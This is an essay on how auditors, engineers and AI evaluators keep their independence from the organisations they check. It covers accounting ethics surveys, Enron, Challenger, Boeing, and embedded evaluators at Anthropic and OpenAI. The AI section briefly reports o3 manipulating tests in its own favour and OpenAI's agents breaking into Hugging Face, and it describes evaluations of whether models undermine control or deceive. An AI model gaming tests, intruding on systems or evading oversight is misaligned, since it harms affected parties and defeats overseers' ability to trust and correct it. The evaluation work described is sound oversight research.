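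The auditors also rated their agreement with statements about the profession, such as "I am proud to tell others that I am an auditor", and about whether they felt more committed to the firm or to their colleagues. Those who identified more strongly with the profession were more likely to say they would report the supervisor and that they would support a colleague who did. But how far up the firm they would take the complaint if nobody acted on it was significantly related only to commitment to the firm over colleagues, not to professional identity. A later paper, *An examination of the layers of workplace influences in ethical judgments* (2009), reports the same pattern.

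This matters for procedures like the one in EI 1000, which requires a junior auditor who can't resolve a concern with the partner to go to the partner's superior. Pride in the profession might be enough to get the junior to speak to the partner, but not to the superior. Loyalty to the firm might help with that second step, but the study covered only reports within the firm, and the same loyalty could easily discourage the junior from going to a regulator.

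Part of the finding about professional identity is nearly circular. One of the statements used to measure that identity was "I feel a responsibility to uphold the standards of public accounting". Unsurprisingly, people who agree with this also say they would report someone for breaking the standards. Loyalty may not always protect colleagues from being reported. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran were surprised to find that people were more willing to report a wrongdoer they were close to.

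### Accountants who refused and accountants who gave in

Surveys of accountants' own experience avoid the problem of imaginary cases, but they depend on memory and candour. The European Federation of Accountants and Auditors for SMEs and the Accountants Association in Poland ran one of the largest, with 662 responses from 23 countries. The magazine Accounting and Business (2017) summarised the results. Most respondents worked in or with small and medium-sized firms, and especially many came from Spain, Germany and Poland.

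Of these accountants, 64% said that somebody had pressed them at some point in their career to act against their professional ethics or the law. The most common request was to postpone recording a cost, which 125 people mentioned. A request to manipulate the value of stock, as in the dispute over the coats, was next with 122. Nobody had promised or given a reward to 88% of them, by their own account, but many understood that the relationship would continue if they agreed.

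About 420 people in the survey reported pressure, but only 304 answered the question about what they had done. Of those, 68% said they had refused and 32% said they had given in. If people who gave in were more likely to skip the question, the true share who gave in is higher than 32%. Many of those who gave in had feared for their jobs, and employees gave in more often than external consultants. The researchers concluded that some distance from the person applying the pressure helps people resist it.

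Some of those who refused argued that they had to protect their professional reputation, or that accountants are bound by professional ethics. Others pointed out that the request broke accounting rules or the law, or said that an accountant couldn't be associated with tax evasion. A few were more practical and treated the request as a sign of a short-term problem they could help solve honestly.

A code can help in such a conversation even if it doesn't change the accountant's mind. An accountant who says "I think this is wrong" invites an argument about their opinion, and perhaps their loyalty. Saying "My profession forbids it" is less personal and suggests that the next accountant would give the same answer. Michael Davis thinks a code should work in much this way. But the survey can't show how often citing the code succeeds, because accountants who gave in may have cited it too.

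About half the respondents had consulted somebody, usually a colleague, and they generally found it helpful. The researchers found no link between consulting somebody and what the accountant then did. This is some evidence against the idea that codes work by encouraging people to seek advice, though accountants may have been more likely to ask for help in harder cases.

A survey of accountants in the UK and Ireland produced similar results. According to ICAS's *One in four accountants under pressure to act unethically, CCAB survey finds*, 65% of those who had come under pressure did not carry out the request, 25% carried it out in part and 10% carried it out in full. Almost 80% of them spoke up against it, so at least one in seven of them must have objected and still done some or all of what was asked. Partial compliance resembles the £38 million compromise over the coats, and the European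 survey may have missed many such cases because its result was only yes or no. The pressure has continued. In a 2024 survey by ACCA, an international accountancy body, 24% of more than 1,100 people in 135 countries said they had come under pressure to act unethically in the previous three years.

None of these surveys compared accountants who had a code with similar people who had none, so they can't show how many would have refused without it. The conference paper *Accountant's Work Ethics in the Light of Empirical Studies*, a weaker source, reports that accounting staff follow their conscience in ethical dilemmas without consulting the professional code. Even if that's generally true, the code may have helped form their conscience during training, and such studies aren't designed to detect that influence.

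### Confidentiality and the public interest

The international code's principle of confidentiality gives accountants a reason to stay silent about wrongdoing. Confidentiality helps auditors do their work, because clients would show them much less if they expected the information to become public. But the public interest sometimes requires somebody outside the company to know.

IESBA dealt with this conflict in its provisions on non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR), which took effect in July 2017. They cover breaches that directly affect the accounts and breaches of laws fundamental to the client's business, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.

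Suppose the retailer's auditors find two sets of invoices, which suggest that the company has been understating the cost of imported coats to avoid customs duty. They first have to understand what happened, and can consult colleagues, a lawyer or their professional body in confidence. They then raise the matter with management, normally at least one level above the people who seem to be involved, and with the board where appropriate. They advise the company to correct the breach, prevent further ones, and tell the authorities if the law or the public interest requires it. The auditors must also report the matter themselves if the law requires them to.

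Next, they judge the company's response. If the board pays the missing duty and replaces the people responsible, the matter may end there. If it does nothing, the auditors must decide whether the public interest calls for further action, considering what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude. They could resign, or they could tell the customs authority even though no law requires them to. Resigning doesn't excuse them from other action the situation needs, and if a new auditor asks why they left, they have to pass on the relevant facts.

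Before going to the authority, the auditors consider how much harm the breach could do to investors, employees or the public, whether the authority can act, and whether the law would protect them from lawsuits and retaliation. Under the code, a report made in good faith doesn't breach confidentiality. The auditors can't report if the law forbids it. If they believe a serious breach is about to happen and will cause substantial harm, they can go to the authority without completing the earlier steps.

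The provisions therefore allow auditors to report but don't require it. IESBA's first draft, in 2012, would have required auditors to report some suspected illegal acts to the authorities, but IESBA dropped the requirement after objections. There is a decent argument for the final version, since a worldwide duty to report would bind accountants in countries where whistleblowers have no legal protection and could be in physical danger. The drawback is that the client knows an auditor who reports has chosen to do so. An auditor who would rather keep the client can also follow every step and honestly conclude that the response of the client's board was good enough.

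### The American duty to report

American law requires auditors to report in a narrower set of cases. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, an auditor who learns of a possible illegal act must inform management and make sure that the board or its audit committee knows, according to GAO. The auditor must then report formally to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior management hasn't dealt with it properly and in time, and that failure is likely to lead the auditor to resign or depart from a standard audit report.

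After that, the deadlines are short. If the auditors give the retailer's board their report on Monday, the board has until Tuesday to notify the SEC and send the auditors a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditors must send their report to the SEC by Wednesday.

| | NOCLAR provisions | Section 10A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the duty | Professional code | Federal law |
| Illegal acts covered | Those that affect the accounts or are fundamental to the business | Those with a material effect on the accounts that management has not put right |
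| Reporting to an authority | Auditors decide, unless a law requires it | Compulsory if the company does not report first |
| Deadline | No fixed number of days | Two business days after the formal report to the board |

Auditors can explain a compulsory report to a client more easily, because they can truthfully say they have no choice. But they rarely make such reports. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000) counted six reports to the SEC in roughly the first four years, and the total had risen to 29 by May 2003. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* put the average at about five a year over 29 years. The reports seem to be serious, since the SEC had taken action against eight of the companies in the first 29 and was still investigating ten.

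The American institute thinks the number is low because companies usually put things right once their auditor complains. In 2000, SEC officials accepted that this was one reason but suggested that some auditors were also deciding that no report was necessary. The SEC had found seven further cases that might have required a report. It concluded that four did not, and the other three became enforcement cases. By May 2003 it had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, and most of those that settled ended in suspensions of one to ten years.

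Both explanations are probably partly right. The conditions leave room for motivated reasoning, since an auditor who doesn't want to report can decide that the act wasn't illegal, that its effect wasn't material or that management has done enough. But the SEC argues that the duty also gives auditors more leverage over management. A board that knows its auditor will otherwise have to go to the SEC has a good reason to correct the accounts first, and if it does, the law has worked even though no report was filed.

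The SEC looks for missing reports partly by reading the forms that companies file when they change auditors, which disclose disagreements with the auditor who left. It received about 2,800 of these forms in the 2002 fiscal year. If an auditor finds an illegal act, says nothing and keeps the client, the company has no reason to file one.

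## Three cases of professional objection under pressure

Official inquiries into the collapse of Enron, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft describe in detail how professionals' objections failed. The investigators could demand internal e-mails and sworn testimony, which survey researchers can't. In each case the people who objected or came under pressure had professional duties, but someone else could make the final decision.

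### Carl Bass and the Enron audit

Enron was one of Arthur Andersen's largest clients. A U.S. Senate subcommittee reported in 2002 that Enron had paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, or $1 million a week. About $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Some of the consulting helped Enron design deals that Andersen's auditors then had to judge, which would be a self-review threat under the international code. For example, Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on transactions with two of Enron's off-the-books partnerships, LJM and Chewco. Most of Enron's directors had no concerns about this arrangement.

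Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, said on television that Enron provided only "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees", according to CFO magazine. His arithmetic was right, since Enron's $52 million in fees was about half of 1% of the $10 billion he gave as the firm's size. According to DeAngelo's theory, a firm with so much other business to lose should have resisted Enron. But the partners who ran the Enron audit probably had more to lose from Enron's departure than the whole firm did. The danger DeAngelo described was real, since Andersen lost its other clients in 2002, but it hadn't made the firm careful enough.

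Carl Bass was a partner in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's other auditors on accounting questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* describes a series of e-mails in which he questioned Enron's accounting. He had doubts about the Raptors, entities that Enron used to keep investment losses out of its results. He also questioned a video-on-demand venture with Blockbuster, on which Enron wanted to show a $50 million gain in 2000, according to Fox News.

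The American institute's code required Bass not to subordinate his judgement to other people's. He seems to have followed that rule, but it gave him no control over the audit opinion, which came from a team led by another partner, David Duncan. Enron's executives complained about Bass, and an Andersen executive's handwritten notes include the line "Client sees need to replace Carl". In February 2001, Berardino visited Enron's headquarters. The next month, Andersen removed Bass from his Enron role at Enron's request, according to the U.S. Senate report.

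In October 2001 Enron reduced its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion because it had accounted for the Raptors wrongly. Andersen had recommended the accounting method and later decided that it broke accounting rules. Bass had been worried about these deals, though the error doesn't prove that all his objections were correct.

Andersen could have taken Bass's concerns to Enron's audit committee, which regularly offered the auditors a chance to speak without management present. The directors said that Andersen had never mentioned the concerns or Bass's removal. They had a motive to plead ignorance, and the Senate investigators found that they had ignored more than a dozen warning signs. In February 1999, for instance, the committee had heard that Enron's accounting was "at the edge" of acceptable practice. The committee members also did little to find out more, and none of those interviewed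 had ever telephoned Andersen. When a senator asked the chairman, Robert Jaedicke, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no and added that such auditors "would not last very long".

### How the objector lost his licence

The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy revoked Bass's licence in June 2008 in a case about Enron's accounts for 1997 and 1998, when he was a partner in charge of some of the audit work. The board did not revoke it because he had objected.

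Enron wanted to keep a partnership called JEDI, and JEDI's debts, out of its accounts. It could do so only if investors independent of Enron had at least $11.49 million at risk in Chewco, JEDI's other partner, which was 3% of Chewco's capital. According to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint*, reserve accounts funded by JEDI protected about $6.6 million of that amount, which would leave at most 1.3% of Chewco's capital at risk. Enron later corrected its treatment of Chewco and JEDI, which removed $405 million of profit from its accounts for 1997 to 2000.

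The judges who heard the disciplinary case called Bass and two colleagues "able auditors" but found that they had relied too heavily on what Enron's managers told them. They recommended that the board admonish Bass and make him pay a penalty and costs. The board thought this was too lenient for serious violations by someone so senior. A trial court declared the revocation void because of the board's closed meetings, but in *Texas State Board of Public Accountancy and Board Members A. Carlos Barrera* (2012), the Texas Court of Appeals reversed that ruling and sent the case back.

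The board charged Bass with violating auditing standards, such as gathering enough evidence and taking professional care, not with lying. Many accountants thought the result was perverse, and one retired professor told the Associated Press that Bass deserved a medal, according to CBS News' *Accountants, Texas Board Still At Odds Over Enron*. But Bass could have been right about the Raptors and still careless in checking the documents on Chewco.

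### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, advised against launching at temperatures below 53°F. Its engineers feared that the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints would not work properly in the cold.

NASA did not accept the recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA had asked for a reassessment and more data. He conceded that the existing data was "not totally conclusive", but said it showed "things going in the wrong direction" and that the forecast was far outside the company's experience. Thiokol's staff left the conference call to talk among themselves, and a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat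 and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation, and the company sent NASA a fax approving the launch. The shuttle broke up the next day, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers had advised against the launch because nobody had shown that the seals were safe in such cold weather. NASA's request for more data meant that the engineers now had to show that the seals were unsafe. When the evidence is weak, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. The clothing retailer's auditor would be in the same position if she had to prove that the coats were worth only £31 million, instead of asking the finance director to prove that they were worth £40 million.

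The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers puts public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer in a way that endangers people, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Many engineers don't belong to the society, but Michael Davis would hold them to the same duty. He built his 1991 essay around the advice to Lund to take off his engineering hat. Davis thinks Lund should have kept it on, because Thiokol needed an engineer's judgement from him.

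The other engineers followed much of the code. They raised their concerns with their employer and with NASA's managers on the call, and some kept objecting after the reversal. But William Rogers, who chaired the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, said that at least three key NASA officials had not heard about the original recommendation or how Thiokol came to reverse it (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The commission concluded that those who made the decision would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Those officials might have said so sincerely after the disaster and still have launched that morning. Even so, the engineers' best chance was probably to appeal to the superiors of the managers on the call. They had only a few hours to realise this, and could reasonably have expected those managers to pass on such a serious dispute.

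Stanley Reinartz, one of the NASA managers on the call, testified that he still thought the discussion had been thorough and professional. If he was sincere, he may not have felt he was withholding a warning.

Thiokol moved McDonald and another objector, Roger Boisjoly, away from their normal work after they testified. The company said publicly that it was proud of the engineers who had spoken to the commission. After criticism from Rogers and Congress, it put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly left the company.

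### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of Boeing's employees to do much of the checking of new aircraft on its behalf. These authorised representatives owe the FAA an honest judgement, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers. FAA rules required Boeing to protect them from interference, so Boeing shared the duty to keep their judgement independent.

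In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to a congressional investigation of the 737 MAX (The New Daily, 2020). Without the number of respondents and the exact question, the percentage is only a rough guide. A single tense conversation and a manager's weekly demands could both count as undue pressure, and neither would prove that anyone had approved something unsafe. But Boeing had this result about two years before the first of the crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

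The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a chapter on production pressure, which describes a countdown clock that managers of the 737 MAX programme kept in a conference room. The committee also found that Boeing had withheld important test results. In a flight simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down, activated unexpectedly. The pilot called this "catastrophic", and federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. On several occasions, authorised representatives did not alert the FAA to potential problems. Some may have been afraid, but others may have thought the problem was minor or that a colleague would report it.

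Reporting to the FAA would not always have been enough. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). One dispute was about whether debris from a broken engine could cut the cables that move the rudder. Boeing doesn't pay the FAA's experts, but their managers can still side with the company.

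The House Transportation Committee (2020) acknowledged that its majority staff had prepared the report, so the other party had less influence over its conclusions. However, the FAA had also been concerned about possible undue pressure on the representatives, and sent Boeing letters of investigation about it in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). Such a letter opens an inquiry but doesn't prove a breach.

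In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for supervisors at Boeing to interfere with the representatives' work for the FAA. Boeing also reorganised the representatives' unit. An expert panel set up under the new law found in 2024 that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly over the treatment of one member of the unit. It alleged that another employee had pressed the member to approve a 737 MAX in time for its delivery date, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The pressure evidently continued after the reforms, but the regulator found out and acted before anyone was hurt.

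### Authority to refuse

Bass and the Thiokol engineers felt enough duty to object, so stricter wording in their codes would probably have made little difference. They needed the power to stop the decisions they objected to, or a direct route to someone who had it. A rule that Andersen's audit team couldn't overrule the standards group might have helped Bass more than another paragraph on integrity, at least if Enron had no say in the group's membership.

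The Boeing representatives came closer to having a veto, because they could refuse to confirm that a design met the FAA's requirements. But this power was weakened because Boeing employed them and could punish them for using it, and the FAA's managers could still side with Boeing. The representatives needed protection from their employer as well as the authority to refuse.

People with authority can also fail without facing retaliation. Lund was in charge of engineering at Thiokol and gave way within a few hours. Bass had far more control over the audits of 1997 and 1998 than over Enron's later accounts, yet he missed a serious error in those earlier audits. A code is more useful to people with authority because they are able to follow it. It could have reminded Lund what his job was, and under the auditing standards Bass was supposed to look for better evidence than managers' assurances.

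### The refusals that nobody investigates

Official inquiries are held after disasters, so they leave out the objections that prevented one. Suppose professionals object to 1,000 dangerous decisions and stop 900 of them. Of the 100 that go ahead, perhaps five cause a disaster large enough for an inquiry. Someone who read only the inquiries would find five objections, all of which failed, and might conclude that objecting is useless, even though it worked nine times out of ten. The real success rate could be much lower, but it can't be estimated from cases like these.

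Successful objections are also hard to recognise. If NASA had waited for a warmer day, the seals might have held and nobody would have known whether the engineers were right. The engineers might even have gained a reputation for excessive caution. Investigators who know the outcome can pick out the important warning more easily than the people who received it, who couldn't distinguish it from the many others that no accident followed.

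Enron did accept one unwelcome finding from its auditors. In 2001 Thomas Bauer, another Andersen partner, saw for the first time a side agreement that clearly showed Chewco had failed the 3% test. According to the Texas Court of Appeals, he told Enron's managers they would have to correct the accounts for 1997 and 1998, and Enron announced the correction on November 8. The test left little room for argument once he had the document, whereas Bass's objections to the Raptors had involved more complicated questions. Enron was also in serious trouble by then, so Andersen had less future income to protect, and the SEC had opened a formal investigation eight days before the announcement. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2. Bauer later lost his licence too, for failing to find the problem in the original audits.

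## What is documented about AI evaluators' independence

The public evidence about AI evaluators is thinner than the evidence from the official inquiries into Enron, Challenger and the 737 MAX. It comes mostly from agreements and reports that evaluators and developers chose to publish, and from some journalism based on unnamed sources. By December 2026 it described in fair detail the pressure that developers could put on evaluators, but included much less about how evaluators responded.

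### Donations, free tokens and a possible buyer

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It does accept access and free tokens, the units of text developers use to measure and charge for the use of their models. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. When it assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

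If a developer withdrew METR's tokens and its access to unreleased models, METR could presumably use donations to replace the tokens but not the access. Donors who give because they fear AI may also hope for alarming findings, much as investors who pay for a credit rating may hope for one that suits their position.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also takes no payment from OpenAI for a pilot assessment that begins in December 2026. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a temporary workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

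Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is harder to classify as an independent evaluator. OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that hopes a developer will buy it has a reason not to annoy that developer. If the report is right, Goodfire passed up that chance, apparently because it thought it could be more valuable in another way, which may or may not mean as an independent judge.

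Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR's staff at Anthropic work on Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices, so in a literal sense they depend on it operationally. The criterion makes more sense if it means that the evaluator could keep operating if the developer ended the arrangement. METR probably could, because it is funded by donations rather than fees from Anthropic and works with several other developers.

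### How long evaluators get

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. But in 2025 METR complained that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models compared with the earlier o1, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. In its survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it said that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch. The two accounts are compatible, because METR could have received an early version and still had little time to test it.

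A short test tends to favour the developer, even if nobody intends it to. METR expected that o3 would have performed better on its tests with more "elicitation effort", meaning work on the instructions and tools that bring out what a model can do. If a model could plan a cyberattack only with tools that took three weeks to build, evaluators who had one week would honestly report that it failed. Short tests can still produce unwelcome findings. In the time it had, METR found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour.

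Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit also had little time to investigate the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

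Mother Jones concludes that the investigation at OpenAI was "not exactly a complete study". The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators themselves admitted the main weaknesses. Three people spent six days on site, which allowed at most 18 working days there. METR's later assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or nearly 140 working days. The two projects had different aims, and the OpenAI investigators could do some of their work elsewhere. Even so, the gap suggests that the depth of an evaluation depends heavily on the developer's invitation.

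The agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026 give evaluators more time. Transluce has six weeks, and six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, have four months. An evaluation that lasts for months needn't end just before a launch, which should reduce the pressure that release dates put on evaluators. But the published terms don't appear to stop OpenAI from launching a model before the evaluators have finished.

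### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on October 15, 2026, gives METR the most extensive access of these arrangements. Employees can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. They can't share customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But a regulator sends those examiners and the bank can't tell them to leave, whereas METR is inside Anthropic by invitation.

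Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. According to Reuters, Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions. Only METR is in the third. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. That prospect gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is reviewing, though it may be sensible to start with a trial period.

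OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to control them and whether OpenAI would notice. It will look at selected models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access, although OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. Goodfire will monitor training runs. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception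 and manipulation, and will be able to read the models' raw reasoning.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, records and systems, which differ between evaluators |
| Choice of evaluators | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four and must approve each member of Transluce's team |
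| Conversations with employees | Employees can share what they would share with a colleague, apart from the excluded subjects | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list |
| Redaction | Anthropic can redact narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can dispute its redactions publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how this affects their conclusions |
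| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | All four can publish, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR and Transluce take none, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing |

The restrictions on conversations may discourage some OpenAI employees from telling Apollo about problems. An employee who wants to do so has to be on the approved list or let OpenAI know about the conversation. In the earlier experiment with audit supervisors, people were less willing to report misconduct if doing so would reveal their identity. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also criticised the lack of access to Slack, OpenAI's internal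 messaging system.

If an approved employee tells Apollo something damaging, Apollo can publish it only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

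OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though Transluce says the details are still open.

Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. This protection is similar to the one many auditors have in a company's audit committee. Like Enron's audit committee, the Safety and Security Committee can help only if people bring their concerns to it and its members act on what they learn.

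### The negotiations over publication

The October and November terms followed an argument over who would control the evaluators' reports. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. But on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed, according to one of them.

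Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Reuters' account of the negotiations depends on anonymous sources who may have had a stake in the result. Its account of existing contracts is better supported, because its reporters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

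The companies have a real reason for concern, since an evaluator who works at several developers could carry secrets from one to another. One measure under discussion was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on a single developer, because they would lose much of the support that, in DeAngelo's model, an auditor gets from its other clients. Another proposal was for the developer's employees to watch the embedded team at work, which could make evaluators less willing to discuss suspicions they were still unsure of.

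*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what evaluators find before the evaluators publish it. Security researchers commonly give companies this time so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before the company repairs it. But if a model is about to launch, even a short delay could let customers start using it before they can read about the flaw. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independence, broad access and protection from retaliation.

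### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

On November 5, METR published an estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

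Readers can see some of the evidence for this. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, or its models might be less tuned to such tests than other companies' are.

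METR disclosed at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. A reader who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue therefore has to rely largely on METR's judgement, and METR warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

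Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

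This defence is plausible and also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redaction can protect the public from a faster race and the company from its competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much each purpose mattered without seeing what Anthropic removed. The redactions didn't hide the main finding, even though it was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. It is less clear whether the finding was bad for business, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and some investors might have been pleased to read that its models were improving twice as fast.

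The report isn't a fair test of the October agreement. McCandlish said that the work had started earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators programme. Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from this report. The October terms limit redactions to narrow categories, so a later report will show whether they allow METR to publish more. Redactions don't always remove so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

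METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also questioned how Anthropic had described the acceleration to the public. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's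 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both "less than a factor of two" and "roughly two" fit 1.97, so the dispute is about emphasis rather than a false statement. An evaluator with less access could not have raised it, because the doubts were in the private version.

METR's case is good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still contradict it publicly. But METR is unusually well placed to do so because it is well known, takes no fees and works with several developers. A small evaluator that needs Anthropic's approval to publish and hopes for better access next year is in a much weaker position.

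### Inside OpenAI

In-house evaluators can lose their jobs as well as their access. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced the November agreements, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been "an awkward overpromise".

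Boise State Public Radio gives no reason for the dismissals from either side. OpenAI's published reply concerns the evaluators' access, which the company says will grow. Nobody has proved in public that OpenAI fired the three for raising concerns or for helping outsiders. The criticism in the report came after they had lost their jobs, though they may have objected privately before then. Dyck and colleagues had the same difficulty with some of the whistleblowers in their study of corporate fraud. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, colleagues who don't know them may become more careful about what they say to outside evaluators.

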